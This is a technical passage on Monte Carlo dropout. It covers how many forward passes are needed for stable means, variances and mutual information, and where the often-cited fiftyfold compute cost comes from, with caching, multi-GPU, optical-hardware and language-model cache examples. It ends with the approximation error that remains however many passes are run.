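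In classification, the same rule holds for the probability of each class. A probability lies between 0 and 1, so its standard deviation across masks is at most 0.5, and the standard error of the average is at most 0.5/√T. That limit is 0.16 for 10 passes, 0.07 for 50 and 0.05 for 100. The standard error comes close to it only when the probability varies widely across masks, as it did for the rotated digit whose class probabilities covered almost the whole range from 0 to 1.

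The formula also gives the number of passes that sampling needs to beat weight averaging. Weight averaging has no sampling error, but its single output differs from μ by some fixed amount b. On average, sampling comes closer to μ once s²/T is smaller than b², which means

T > s²/b²

For the two-unit network described earlier, μ is 0.16, s² is 0.134 and weight averaging gives 0, so b is 0.16 and sampling is better from six passes onwards. With the same s² but a b of only 0.02, sampling would need 337 passes. A few random passes can therefore give a worse prediction than one ordinary pass, particularly when weight averaging is already accurate.

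### The error of the uncertainty estimate

The usual estimate of s² from T outputs is

V = [(ŷ₁ − ȳ_T)² + … + (ŷ_T − ȳ_T)²] / (T − 1)

It equals s² on average, but any one estimate can be far off. Pim and Pryer give its variance for outputs of any distribution:

Var[V] = (1/T) · [μ₄ − s⁴ (T − 3)/(T − 1)]

The fourth central moment, μ₄, is the average of (ŷ − μ)⁴ over all masks. Raising the deviations to the fourth power gives the most extreme outputs a very large influence. For Gaussian outputs μ₄ is 3s⁴, and the formula simplifies to 2s⁴/(T − 1). Taking the square root and dividing by s² gives the relative error:

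relative error of V = √(2/(T − 1))

The relative error of the estimated variance is 47 per cent for 10 passes, 20 per cent for 50 and 10 per cent for 200. The relative error of the standard deviation is about half as large, so 50 passes give the width of an error bar to within about 10 per cent.

Dropout outputs need not be Gaussian. If most masks give nearly the same output and a few give a very different one, μ₄ is larger relative to s⁴ and the estimate is less accurate. In the two-unit network, where 16 per cent of masks give 1 and the rest give 0, μ₄ is 4.4 times s⁴.

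| Passes (T) | Standard error of the mean, as a share of s | Relative error of the variance, Gaussian outputs | Relative error of the variance, two-unit network | Chance that all outputs of the two-unit network are 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 45% | 71% | 89% | 42% |
| 10 | 32% | 47% | 61% | 17% |
| 50 | 14% | 20% | 26% | 0.016% |
| 200 | 7% | 10% | 13% | practically 0 |
| 1,000 | 3% | 4% | 6% | practically 0 |

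In the last column, ten passes can miss the uncertainty entirely, which is worse than estimating it imprecisely. Each pass returns 0 with probability 0.84, so all ten return 0 with probability 0.84^10, or about 17 per cent. The estimated mean and variance are then both 0, although the true standard deviation is 0.367. Because the passes agree completely, a user would have no sign that anything was missing. With 50 passes, the chance that all return 0 falls to 0.84^50, or about 0.016 per cent.

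Rarer outputs need more passes. An output that occurs with probability r needs about 3/r passes to have a 95 per cent chance of appearing at least once. That is 18 passes for the two-unit network, about 300 for an output that 1 per cent of masks produce, and about 3,000 for one in a thousand. Seeing the output once is not enough to measure how often it occurs. If 1 per cent of masks output 1 and the others output 0, the relative error of the estimated variance is about 140 per cent with 50 passes and still 70 per cent with 200.

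### Measures that come out too low

Random sampling error can go in either direction. Several common measures are also biased, so with few passes they are too low on average.

Gal and Ghahramani estimate the variance of the outputs by dividing the sum of squared deviations by T, the number of passes, instead of T − 1. The outputs lie closer to their own average than to the true mean, so this estimate is too low by a fraction 1/T on average, which is 10 per cent for ten passes and 2 per cent for fifty.

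The log-likelihood is too low because of Jensen's inequality. The logarithm is a curve that flattens as it rises, so overestimating a probability raises the score by less than underestimating it by the same amount lowers it. If P is the exact averaged probability of the correct answer and v is the variance of that probability across masks, the score is too low by about

v / (2TP²)

The factor 1/P² makes the bias largest when the correct answer has a low probability. In regression, the bias also grows with the precision τ, because the bell curves in the mixture become narrower and fewer of them reach the observed value. If the outputs are Gaussian and the observed value equals their mean, the log-likelihood with 50 passes is too low by about 0.002 when the outputs have the same standard deviation as the noise, and by about 0.07 when their standard deviation is ten times that of the noise.

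A log-likelihood computed with 10 passes is a fair score for a system that will predict with 10 passes, but it is too low as an estimate of what the full average would achieve. Comparing one method at 10 passes with another at 1,000 therefore favours the second, even if their posterior predictives are equally good.

Mutual information has a similar bias. The average entropy of the passes is correct on average for any T, but the entropy of the averaged prediction, from which it is subtracted, is too low, since the entropy is also a curve that bends downwards. When the passes differ only moderately, mutual information is approximately

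½ · Σ_c Var(p_c) / P_c

where the sum runs over the classes, Var(p_c) is the variance of a class probability across masks and P_c is its mean. An estimate from T passes measures deviations from the average of those same passes, which reduces each variance by a factor of about 1 − 1/T. The mutual information shrinks by about the same factor. With one pass it is exactly zero, because a single pass can't disagree with itself.

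An example with two classes shows the size of both effects. Suppose half of the masks give the correct class a probability of 0.9 and the other half give it 0.1. The average results for different T are:

| Passes (T) | Log-likelihood | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1.204 | 0 |
| 2 | −0.949 | 0.184 |
| 10 | −0.729 | 0.335 |
| 50 | −0.700 | 0.362 |
| Unlimited | −0.693 | 0.368 |

The bias in mutual information has little effect on how inputs rank when they are all scored with the same number of passes T, because it shrinks every value by about the same factor. It does matter for fixed thresholds. If a hospital sends a scan to a doctor whenever the mutual information exceeds 0.35, and chose that threshold using 100 passes, it will send fewer scans when it uses ten. Choosing the threshold with the same T that the system will use avoids this problem.

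### Class labels and accuracy

Sampling error changes a classifier's label only if it pushes the average across the boundary between two classes. Suppose one of two classes has an average probability of 0.8, with a standard deviation of 0.3 across masks. The average of four passes has a standard error of 0.15, so the boundary at 0.5 is two standard errors away. If we treat the four-pass average as Gaussian, it gives the same label as unlimited passes about 98 per cent of the time. If the average probability is 0.55 with the same standard deviation, the same reliability takes (2 × 0.3 / 0.05)² = 144 passes.

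Accuracy over a whole test set still levels off early, because most inputs in a typical test set are not close to the decision boundary. For those that are, choosing the less probable class lowers expected accuracy only slightly. If a well-calibrated binary classifier gives one class a probability of 0.55, the other is correct 45 per cent of the time.

*Bayesian SegNet* (Kendall, Badrinarayanan and Cipolla, 2015) gives an early measurement of how accuracy changes with the number of passes. The network labels every pixel of an image, for example as road, car or pedestrian. Kendall and colleagues measured the share of correctly labelled pixels on CamVid, a set of street scenes, and averaged the results over five trials. With a dropout rate of 0.5, sampling became more accurate than weight averaging after about 6 passes and stopped improving after about 40.

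Kendall and colleagues compared weight averaging with 50 samples for six arrangements of dropout in a small version of SegNet, and the advantage of sampling was less consistent than the curve suggests. SegNet has an encoder, which condenses the image into coarse features, and a decoder, which expands these into a label for each pixel. The table gives the percentage of pixels labelled correctly and the mean intersection over union across classes. For each class, the intersection over union is the number of pixels that both the network and the true labelling assign to it, as a percentage of the number that at least one of them assigns to it.

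| Position of dropout | Correct pixels: weight averaging | Correct pixels: 50 samples | Intersection over union: weight averaging | Intersection over union: 50 samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No dropout | 82.9 | – | 46.4 | – |
| After each encoder unit | 80.6 | 81.6 | 53.4 | 54.0 |
| After each decoder unit | 82.4 | 82.6 | 48.8 | 46.1 |
| After every unit | 79.9 | 79.8 | 54.2 | 54.0 |
| After the central four encoder and decoder units | 81.1 | 81.6 | 55.7 | 55.8 |
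| Between encoder and decoder | 82.9 | 82.7 | 53.1 | 53.2 |
| Before the final classifier | 84.2 | 84.2 | 46.9 | 46.8 |

Sampling raised the intersection over union in three arrangements of dropout and lowered it in three. Most of the differences are 0.2 points or less and are probably noise. The largest is a loss of 2.7 points, with dropout in the decoder only. In the arrangement Kendall and colleagues chose, with dropout in the central units, training with dropout raised the score from 46.4 to 55.7, and using 50 samples added 0.1. On this measure, one deterministic pass was enough, although it provides no uncertainty map.

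Li, Wang and colleagues (2017), in *On the Compactness, Efficiency, and Representation of 3D Convolutional Networks*, used fewer passes to divide brain scans into 155 structures, taking a majority vote of ten samples for each voxel (a three-dimensional pixel). The Dice score, which measures the overlap between the predicted and reference regions, rose from 82.05 to 84.34 per cent. We can't attribute the gain to the vote alone, because the dropout version also had an additional layer and a different training procedure. Li and colleagues conjectured that a compact network might need fewer samples for good uncertainty estimates because its parameters interact less.

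These segmentation results date from early in the method's history, and the networks are long out of date. The more recent *Continuum Dropout for Neural Differential Equations* (Lee, Oh and colleagues, 2025) also finds that accuracy levels off early, in networks whose hidden state changes continuously over time according to a learned equation. Its form of dropout pauses randomly chosen components of that state for random intervals. Lee, Oh and colleagues tested 1 to 20 passes on recognising spoken words (the Speech Commands dataset) and classifying small photographs (CIFAR-100). The table gives accuracy in per cent for four of their eight models. For the photographs, a prediction counts as correct if the right class is among the network's top five.

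| Passes | Speech, Neural CDE | Speech, ANCDE | Speech, Neural LSDE | Photographs, Neural ODE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained without dropout | 91.0 | 76.0 | 92.7 | 74.5 |
| 1 | 90.8 | 76.2 | 93.1 | 76.4 |
| 3 | 92.9 | 78.2 | 93.2 | 76.8 |
| 5 | 94.0 | 79.4 | 93.2 | 76.2 |
| 10 | 94.5 | 79.3 | 93.3 | 76.5 |
| 20 | 94.3 | 79.3 | 93.2 | 76.4 |

The first two speech models gain about three points between one pass and five, then change little. The third speech model and the photograph classifier barely change with more passes, and the classifier's differences between rows are about as large as the variation between repeated runs. Lee and colleagues used five passes in their other experiments.

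Their procedure averages the final hidden states and runs the classifier once on the result, whereas ordinary MC dropout averages the class probabilities. The sample curve of an ordinary dropout network may therefore level off at a different point.

### Comparing and ranking uncertainties

Many applications need only to rank predictions by uncertainty, for example to decide which ones a person should check first. Ranking takes far fewer passes than estimating each variance precisely. Suppose the outputs for two inputs are Gaussian and one standard deviation is twice the other. Ten passes per input rank the two correctly about 97 per cent of the time. If the standard deviations differ by only 20 per cent, ten passes rank them correctly about 70 per cent of the time, and fifty passes about 90 per cent.

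Roy, Conjeti and colleagues (2018), in *Inherent Brain Segmentation Quality Control from Fully ConvNet Monte Carlo Sampling*, used 15 passes to find which of their network's outlines of 33 brain structures were unreliable, without correct outlines to compare against. They measured how much each structure's volume varied between passes and how much the 15 outlines overlapped. The overlap correlated with the true Dice score at 0.78 to 0.90 on four sets of scans, including scans of children and of patients with Alzheimer's disease, two groups absent from the training data. The variation in volume correlated at −0.71 to −0.86, negative because a volume that varies a lot indicates a poor outline.

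The 15 passes took less than two minutes per scan. Roy and colleagues state that performance levels off at that number, but they do not plot performance against the number of passes. For Gaussian outputs, a standard deviation estimated from 15 passes has a relative error of about 19 per cent. That would be poor for an error bar, but the correlations show that the ranking was still useful.

A small T is more of a problem for some measures of uncertainty than for others. Li and colleagues define a voxel's uncertainty as the share of samples that disagree with the majority vote. With ten samples, this share can only be a multiple of 10 per cent. If 5 per cent of all masks would give a different label, the ten samples will all agree 60 per cent of the time, and the measured uncertainty will then be zero. Averaging probabilities instead of counting votes avoids this restriction to fixed steps,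 because the probabilities can vary from pass to pass even when the label does not.

### Error bars and searches for the most uncertain input

Gal and Ghahramani used 1,000 passes to draw the uncertainty bands for their carbon dioxide example. They also drew the bands with ten passes and judged by eye that these gave a reasonable estimate of both the mean and the uncertainty. With ten passes, the typical error in the width of a band is about 23 per cent, so readers can still tell wide bands from narrow ones. That may be enough for reading a plot, but an engineer who uses the band to set a safety margin needs more passes.

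Grefsrud, Buanes and Blaser (2025), in *Calibrated and uncertain?*, compared six ways of estimating uncertainty on artificial two-class problems with two input features and known true probabilities. They used 200 passes for MC dropout and report that using 50 or 500 instead made no significant difference to the results. For a single input with Gaussian outputs, the relative error of the estimated variance would fall from 20 per cent with 50 passes to 6 per cent with 500. But many of their results are averages over large sets of points, including a test set of 10,000, and averaging largely cancels the random errors of individual estimates. Their finding therefore supports using 50 passes to evaluate a method on a dataset, but is weaker evidence that 50 are enough for the error bar of a single prediction.

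The cancellation does not help someone searching for the single most uncertain input. Parekh and Bekemeyer (2026), in *Goal-Driven Adaptive Sampling Strategies for Machine Learning Models Predicting Fields*, trained a network to predict the pressure and friction on an aircraft's surface, which takes less compute than simulating the air flow. They used the network's uncertainty to help choose which flight condition to simulate next. For each input, they ran 10,000 passes, calculated lift and drag from each predicted surface, and took the mean and variance of the results. For Gaussian outputs, 10,000 passes give the variance a relative error of 1.4 per cent.

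Such precision is useful in a search of this kind because the highest of many noisy estimates tends to be an overestimate. If 1,000 inputs all had the same true variance, the highest estimate would be nearly 80 per cent too high with 50 passes per input, but only about 5 per cent too high with 10,000. Before each new simulation, Parekh and Bekemeyer calculated the mean and standard deviation at 1,000 inputs, which takes 10 million passes. They then fitted two simpler models to these values and used them for the search, because running MC dropout at every point the search visited would have been too slow.

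Even so, they found that the dropout uncertainty sometimes varied erratically between rounds. Sampling error is an unlikely cause with 10,000 passes. A more plausible cause is that they retrained the network after every new simulation, so the uncertainty in each round came from a different set of weights.

### Choosing T for a particular network

The formulas above need s² and μ₄, which vary across networks and inputs, but a pilot run can measure the sampling error directly. The standard procedure, which Pim and Pryer describe, is to draw M independent sets of T passes for the same input, calculate the mean and variance of each set, and see how much the M results differ. This takes M × T passes per input. Using 20 sets of 50 takes 1,000 passes, which is practical for a few dozen validation inputs even when it would be far too slow in deployment.

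The pilot inputs should include some difficult ones. On easy inputs almost all masks agree, so s² is small and five passes look sufficient. Difficult inputs are usually the reason for wanting an uncertainty estimate, and they need the most passes to get a stable one. A fixed T has to be large enough for them, so it wastes passes on the easy inputs. A system can avoid this waste if it can decide when to stop for each input separately.

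## Where does the fiftyfold cost come from, and when is it smaller?

The fiftyfold figure comes from a short passage about speed in the 2017 paper by Kendall and Gal. Their network had dropout in every part, and their graphics processor (GPU) had too little memory to run many passes in parallel. When dropout is used only late in the network, fifty passes can need only a few per cent more arithmetic than one.

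### The 2017 measurement

Kendall and Gal used a DenseNet, where each layer receives the outputs of all earlier layers in its block. One pass over a 640 by 480 pixel image took 150 milliseconds on an Nvidia Titan X GPU. They averaged 50 passes, following Bayesian SegNet, and wrote that this often made prediction 50 times slower. At 150 milliseconds each, 50 passes take 7.5 seconds.

The DenseNet has a dropout layer after each convolution, so each sample changes the output of the first convolution and every later layer has to run again. Memory was also an obstacle. A GPU can process 50 copies of an image as one batch, with different masks for each copy, but each copy needs its own activations. These take a lot of memory in a DenseNet because it has to keep the outputs of early layers until later layers have used them.

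The same paper contains a kind of sampling that Kendall and Gal describe as adding negligible compute. To model aleatoric uncertainty in classification, they run the network once, then add random noise to its final scores many times and convert each noisy version into probabilities. The extra compute in MC dropout comes from running the network repeatedly, since generating random numbers takes little compute.

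According to Kendall and Gal, the slow-down depends on the network. They considered sampling computationally efficient for networks such as ResNet, an image classifier in which, they said, only the last few layers contain dropout.

The 7.5-second figure is out of date because GPUs have become much faster since 2017. The factor of 50 doesn't depend on hardware speed, since a faster processor shortens one pass and fifty passes by the same proportion.

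### Latency, arithmetic, energy and memory

Gal and Ghahramani claimed in 2016 that concurrent passes take no longer than a single one. This is consistent with the fiftyfold slow-down because the two describe different situations. Parallel hardware can reduce latency, the time from receiving an input to finishing the prediction, but it doesn't reduce the total arithmetic.

The table shows the cost of T passes relative to one pass, for a network with dropout throughout.

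| | One pass after another | One batch on one processor | One pass on each of T processors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latency | T times | between 1 and T times | about the same, plus communication |
| Arithmetic | T times | T times | T times |
| Energy | about T times | up to about T times | about T times |
| Memory for activations | the same | up to T times | the same on each processor |
| Copies of the weights | 1 | 1 | T |

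Inference compute is usually measured in multiply-adds, each of which is one multiplication followed by one addition. In *ComBiNet*, Ferianc, Manocha and colleagues (2021) counted 24.9 billion multiply-adds for one pass of a DenseNet over a 224 by 224 pixel image, and 30.8 billion for Bayesian SegNet. Fifty passes therefore take about 1.2 trillion and 1.5 trillion, respectively.

Ferianc and colleagues reduced the total compute by using networks that need less of it per pass. Their smallest network needs 4.2 billion multiply-adds per pass, so 50 passes take 210 billion, about a sixth as many as 50 passes of the DenseNet. Fifty passes still take fifty times as much compute as one pass of the same network. The smallest network's mean intersection over union on the CamVid street scenes was 66.1, compared with 67.4 for a DenseNet with MC dropout.

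A Titan X draws up to 250 watts, so at full power one 150-millisecond pass of Kendall and Gal's network uses 37.5 joules, and 50 passes use 1,875 joules. Fifty of these cards running in parallel could finish in about 150 milliseconds, but they would use the same total energy.

Concurrent passes cost no extra time only if a single pass leaves most of the processor idle. Small batches wasted a lot of time when Klein ran LeNet-5, a small image classifier, as a variational network with 30 samples per prediction on an ARM Cortex-A72, a processor for small devices. A batch of 10 images took 1,196 milliseconds and a batch of 100 took 2,708. The larger batch took only 2.3 times as long, so most of the time for the smaller one must have been overhead that doesn't grow with the number of images.

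A busy server has no spare capacity, so 50 passes for one user take the place of single passes for 50 users.

### Running the early layers once

A mask has no effect on the layers that come before it. If the first dropout layer is deep inside the network, the system can run the earlier layers once, store their output and start every pass from there.

Let f be the fraction of one pass's work that comes before the first dropout layer. The system does this work once and the remaining fraction, 1 − f, T times. Relative to one ordinary pass, the cost is

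cost ratio = f + T(1 − f)

| Fraction before the first dropout layer (f) | T = 10 | T = 50 | T = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 50 | 100 |
| 0.5 | 5.5 | 25.5 | 50.5 |
| 0.9 | 1.9 | 5.9 | 10.9 |
| 0.99 | 1.1 | 1.5 | 2.0 |

The ratio can also be written as 1 + (T − 1)(1 − f), because each extra pass adds only the repeated part. For 50 passes to take less than twice the compute of one, the repeated part must be less than 1/49, or about 2 per cent, of the work in a single pass.

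Dropout confined to the last layers of a classifier can still cover many of its weights, because those layers often hold many weights but account for little of the arithmetic. VGG-16, an image classifier from 2014, needs about 15.5 billion multiply-adds per image. Its dropout is in the fully connected layers at the end, and only about 21 million multiply-adds come after the first dropout layer. Running that last part fifty times instead of once therefore adds about 7 per cent to the arithmetic.

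The compute needed for sampling depends more on the position of the first dropout layer than on the number of dropout layers. A single dropout layer after the first convolution makes almost the whole network run again for each mask.

### Measurements on an object detector and a U-Net

Kraus and Dietmayer (2019) measured the effect of this caching in *Uncertainty Estimation in One-Stage Object Detection*. They trained a version of YOLOv3, a network that finds objects in an image, to detect pedestrians in street scenes. Most of its computation is in a feature extractor without dropout, and they put dropout, at a rate of 0.1, in 15 of the later layers. For each image they ran the extractor once, stacked T copies of its output into a batch and ran the later layers on the whole batch.

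The table compares measured times for images of 1024 by 1920 pixels with the times the formula predicts. Setting f to 0.865 makes the formula match the measurement at 50 passes.

| Passes | Time (milliseconds) | Measured ratio | Formula with f = 0.865 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, with dropout off | 120 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 203 | 1.7 | 1.5 |
| 10 | 257 | 2.1 | 2.2 |
| 20 | 411 | 3.4 | 3.6 |
| 40 | 743 | 6.2 | 6.3 |
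| 50 | 912 | 7.6 | 7.6 |
| 100 | 1,907 | 15.9 | 14.3 |

The formula's predictions are within 10 per cent of every measurement. Without caching, 50 passes at 120 milliseconds each would have taken 6 seconds instead of 0.9.

Even with the copies in one batch, each extra pass added about 11 milliseconds between 5 and 10 passes, and about 20 milliseconds between 50 and 100. The GPU evidently had little spare capacity.

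Most of the improvement in detection came within the first five passes. The miss rate (lower is better) fell from 10.91 with dropout off to 10.38 with five passes and 10.33 with fifty. Five passes, which used 1.7 times the compute of one, would be enough for someone who wanted only better detections, but a stable uncertainty estimate needs more passes.

A U-Net with dropout throughout shows what happens without caching. Liang and Sajedi (2020), in *Deep Bayesian U-Nets for Efficient, Robust and Reliable Post-Disaster Damage Localization*, trained one to find earthquake damage in a simulated ten-storey building from vibration records. Dropout comes before every main block of the network. The average time per record on an Nvidia GTX 1080 was:

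| Passes | 5 | 10 | 20 | 50 | 100 | 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Milliseconds | 0.34 | 0.63 | 1.26 | 3.13 | 6.29 | 12.48 |

Each pass takes about 0.063 milliseconds whether there are 10 or 200, so the total time rises almost exactly in proportion to T, as the formula implies when f is close to 0.

Sampling therefore makes the U-Net nearly fifty times slower, but this hardly matters, because at 3.13 milliseconds per record one GPU could still assess about 19,000 buildings in a minute. Sampling slows Kraus and Dietmayer's detector by a much smaller factor, but at 912 milliseconds per image it is far too slow for a moving car.

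How much delay is acceptable depends on the application. In *Uncertainty Quantification in Machine Learning for Biosignal Applications*, de Jong, Sburlea and Valdenegro-Toro (2023) reviewed 53 papers on signals such as heart (ECG) and brain (EEG) recordings. They warn that a 100-fold increase in the computation needed for prediction can be prohibitive for ECG or EEG monitoring, which has to run in real time. But they suggest that a delay of hours or days may be justified for a diagnosis if it improves the uncertainty estimates. They make that argument for MCMC, but it applies to any slow method.

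Scoring a night's sleep from an EEG leaves time for many passes. According to de Jong and colleagues, a neurologist typically takes about two hours to do it. Sleep specialists divide the recording into 30-second segments, so eight hours make 960 segments. If one pass over a segment takes 5 milliseconds, 100 passes over every segment take eight minutes.

### What dropout in the last layers gives up

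Restricting dropout to the last layers reduces the compute needed for sampling because it treats all the earlier weights as certain. The passes then show how much the prediction depends on the last layers' weights, given the features from the earlier layers, but not whether those features are wrong.

Suppose the fixed layers turn a photograph of a fox into the same list of numbers as a photograph of a dog. Each mask in the last layers then gives the same output for both photographs. If the passes consistently classify the dog as a dog, they classify the fox as a dog just as consistently, and more passes don't help. Researchers call this feature collapse. With dropout in the early layers, different masks produce different features, so the predictions for the fox may differ between passes.

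Late dropout can also lose some of dropout's benefit in training. Liang and Sajedi trained 104 versions of their U-Net, with 13 dropout rates, four arrangements of dropout layers and two ways of weighting the classes. The five most accurate versions on validation data all had dropout before every block. The best reached a mean class accuracy of 97.0 per cent, while the worst of the 104, with a single dropout layer and a rate of 0.05, reached 89.2 per cent. These accuracy figures don't show which arrangement gives the best uncertainty estimates.

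Using dropout throughout a network has its own problems. Kraus and Dietmayer mention another group's detector that did not train successfully when every layer of one component had dropout. In their own network, raising the dropout rate from 0.1 to 0.2 made detection worse.

There is also some evidence for making only the last layer random. For example, Kristiadi and colleagues proved that this can limit overconfidence, but their proof covers Gaussian weights, not dropout masks.

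Klein tested a different last-layer method, in which one shared network feeds several output layers, called heads. A training penalty pushes the heads to disagree on unfamiliar inputs. On images of handwritten digits, this disagreement separated familiar images from unfamiliar ones about as well as disagreement among five separate networks. Klein cautions that the heads are less expressive than separate networks, especially if the shared layers produce features with little variety. The result depends on the penalty, and dropout training has no equivalent.

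His timings apply to last-layer dropout, because running ten heads on shared features takes the same arithmetic as running the last layers with ten masks. He timed one network, one network with ten heads, and ten complete networks on two ARM processors. He did this for a small network with two hidden layers of 50 units, using batches of 1,000 inputs, and for LeNet-5, using batches of 128 images.

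| Network | Version | Multiply-adds (millions) | Cortex-A72 (milliseconds) | Cortex-A76 (milliseconds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small network | One network | 2.6 | 0.99 | 0.46 |
| Small network | Ten heads | 7.8 | 2.93 | 1.22 |
| Small network | Ten networks | 26.0 | 9.92 | 4.58 |
| LeNet-5 | One network | 36.0 | 8.17 | 2.55 |
| LeNet-5 | Ten heads | 37.0 | 7.94 | 2.96 |
| LeNet-5 | Ten networks | 360.5 | 81.69 | 25.49 |

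Ten complete networks take about ten times as long as one in every case. Ten heads triple the arithmetic of the small network but add 2.7 per cent to that of LeNet-5, which does nearly all of its work before the heads. Solving the cost formula for f gives 0.78 for the small network and 0.997 for LeNet-5. With fifty heads, the small network would need about 12 times the arithmetic it needs with one head, and LeNet-5 about 1.15 times.

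These times come from code that a compiler had tuned for each processor. Without tuning, one LeNet-5 took 59 milliseconds on the Cortex-A72 instead of 8, and ten heads took 62. Comparing the untuned heads with the tuned single network would make the heads look 7.6 times slower, although they add almost no arithmetic. Published slow-downs can therefore depend on how well the software was tuned as well as on how much computation sampling adds.

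### Splitting the passes between processors

If dropout has to be throughout the network, splitting the passes across several processors can still reduce latency. Özdemir, Streit and colleagues (2026) tested this on up to 16 GPUs in *Sampling Parallelism for Fast and Efficient Bayesian Learning*. Each GPU holds a complete copy of the network, receives the same input and runs its share of the samples. Each needs its own random seed, since otherwise they would all draw the same masks.

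Their timings are for training. They define efficiency as the time to run a given number of samples on one GPU, divided by the time to run p times as many on p GPUs. At 100 per cent efficiency, extra samples take no extra time if there are enough GPUs to run them.

- **Image classifier.** A Bayesian version of a vision transformer, with a Gaussian distribution for each weight, kept almost the same efficiency up to 16 GPUs.
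- **Weather model.** This network has over 200 million parameters, and only two samples fitted on one GPU. Efficiency stayed above 90 per cent on up to four GPUs and fell to 80 per cent on eight.
- **Electricity forecaster.** This small network, with two hidden layers of 128 units, was the only one with MC dropout. Its efficiency fell sharply beyond four GPUs.

At 80 per cent efficiency, the weather model takes 1.25 times as long to run 16 samples on eight GPUs as to run two samples on one. It therefore uses ten times as much GPU time for eight times as many samples. Splitting the passes across GPUs shortens the wait but increases the total GPU time.

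The electricity forecaster scaled poorly because its passes were so short that communication between the GPUs took up much of the time. The GPUs exchange an update for every weight after each training step but send only their outputs during prediction, so prediction should scale better than these measurements suggest. A network this small can usually run all its passes as one batch on a single GPU.

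Özdemir and colleagues point out that averaging the standard deviations from different GPUs doesn't give the standard deviation of all the samples. The same is true of variances. Suppose one GPU produced the first two of the four regression outputs used earlier, 1.9, 2.0, 2.1 and 2.4, and another produced the last two. The variances within the pairs are 0.0025 and 0.0225, which average to 0.0125, but the variance of all four outputs is 0.035. The average is too low because it leaves out the difference between the pairs' means, 1.95 and 2.25.

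Each GPU can instead send the sum of its outputs and the sum of their squares. These totals give the exact mean and variance over all the passes, and the amount of communication doesn't grow with T. For classification, each GPU sends its summed class probabilities, plus its summed entropies if the user wants the mutual information.

### Hardware that supplies the randomness

An ordinary processor has to generate random numbers and repeat the arithmetic for each sample. Analogue hardware, which computes with physical quantities such as light intensity, is inherently noisy. A Bayesian network can use this noise, which engineers usually treat as a defect, as its source of random samples.

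Klein describes a prototype chip that he developed with optical hardware specialists. It computes with chaotic light, whose intensity fluctuates at random, and it multiplies by dimming the light and adds by combining beams. The chip splits the light's broad range of wavelengths into channels with separate random fluctuations, so it can pass several samples through the same weights at once.

The chip cannot draw new weights for every sample because the material that stores them changes too slowly. Klein and his collaborators therefore kept the weights fixed and put the randomness in the activations, as dropout does. Noise normally rises with the brightness of the signal. To control the two separately, they represented the same total brightness with either a few strong pulses, for more noise, or many weak ones, for less.

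The test network was a modified LeNet-5 in which only the average-pooling layers were random. It was trained on the digits 0 to 8, and its mutual information was clearly higher for images of the digit 9, which it had never seen. The chip has few weights and low precision, and it can't represent negative numbers because light intensities can only add. This is a proof of concept for small networks, and large networks still run their passes on GPUs.

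### Language models

MC dropout requires especially heavy computation in language models that generate long texts. A language model produces one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Each attention layer compares the newest token with all the earlier ones, using two lists of numbers for each earlier token, called the key and the value. The model stores these lists in an attention cache, so it needs to run only the newest token through the network at each step.

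Each dropout mask changes the activations, which changes the keys and values in the following layers. Fifty masks therefore need fifty caches, and the system has to process the prompt fifty times. At each step, the system averages the fifty masked networks' probabilities for the next token, chooses a token and passes it to all fifty networks.

In a model with 8 billion weights and 32 layers, where the key and the value have 1,024 numbers each per layer, each token takes 131 kilobytes of cache at two bytes per number. A text of 8,000 tokens takes about 1 gigabyte, so the caches for fifty masks take about 52 gigabytes, while the weights take only 16. MC dropout stores a single copy of the weights, but in this example that saving matters less than the memory for the caches.

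Generating fifty answers from an ordinary language model takes less compute than drawing fifty dropout samples, because all the answers can share one cache for the prompt. But they all come from the same weights and differ only through the random choice of tokens, so they don't sample the dropout distribution.

A mask stands for one setting of the weights, so it should stay the same for the whole text. Drawing a new mask for every token would let a system save memory by keeping a single cache, but that cache would mix keys and values from many different networks, and the prediction would not correspond to any one of them.

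Late dropout also reduces the memory and arithmetic here. If only the last two of the 32 layers have dropout, all the masks can share the caches of the first 30. Fifty masks then need 30 + 2 × 50 = 130 layer caches, about four times the 32 needed without dropout, and the arithmetic rises by about the same factor. Dropout applied only after the last attention layer needs no extra caches, because nothing after that point feeds into one. The warning about fixed features applies here too, because the masks leave almost all of the model unchanged.

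The derivation of MC dropout assumes that the network has learned to predict well under random masks. Developers often train large language models without dropout, because the models see most of their training text only once or a few times and have little opportunity to overfit. Turning dropout on afterwards damages such a model at random. The passes will disagree, but their disagreement measures how sensitive the model is to missing units, which may not match its uncertainty about the answer.

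Fine-tuning the model with dropout can supply the missing training. A common, lightweight form of fine-tuning keeps the original weights fixed and trains small additional matrices, called adapters, often with dropout on their inputs. The dropout distribution then covers only the adapters, not the uncertainty about the billions of original weights. Adapters are usually in every layer, including the first, so f is close to 0 and each mask again needs its own cache and pass over the prompt.

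## What error remains however many passes are run?

More passes bring an MC dropout prediction closer to its average over all masks, but that average generally differs from the true posterior predictive. Let μ* be the mean of the true posterior predictive. With μ and s² as before, the mean and variance of the output across masks, the expected squared distance between the average of T passes and μ* is

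E[(ȳ_T − μ*)²] = (μ − μ*)² + s²/T

Extra passes shrink only the second term, the sampling error. The first term, the approximation error in the mean, remains. The spread across masks also has an approximation error, which is often the larger problem.

### More data do not narrow the spread

A posterior should narrow as data accumulate. Ian Osband objected in a 2016 workshop paper, *Risk versus Uncertainty in Deep Learning*, that the dropout distribution does not narrow in this way when the dropout rate is fixed.

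A model with one weight shows why. Suppose that N measurements of an unknown quantity average 2 and have noise of variance 1, and that the weight's prior is a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. The true posterior is then a bell curve with mean 2N/(N + 1) and standard deviation 1/√(N + 1).

With a dropout rate of 0.2, the weight equals some number m with probability 0.8 and 0 with probability 0.2. Leaving out constants, the variational loss is

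(N/2) · [0.8(m − 2)² + 0.2 · 2²] + 0.4m²

Its minimum is at m = 2N/(N + 1), exactly the true posterior mean. But the dropout distribution around m has mean 0.8m and standard deviation 0.4m:

| Measurements (N) | True mean | True standard deviation | Dropout mean | Dropout standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.71 | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| 10 | 1.82 | 0.30 | 1.45 | 0.73 |
| 100 | 1.98 | 0.10 | 1.58 | 0.79 |
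| 10,000 | 2.00 | 0.01 | 1.60 | 0.80 |

The dropout spread doubles as N goes from 1 to 10,000. The penalty on m matters less as N rises, so m moves away from zero, and the spread grows in proportion because it is a fixed fraction of m.

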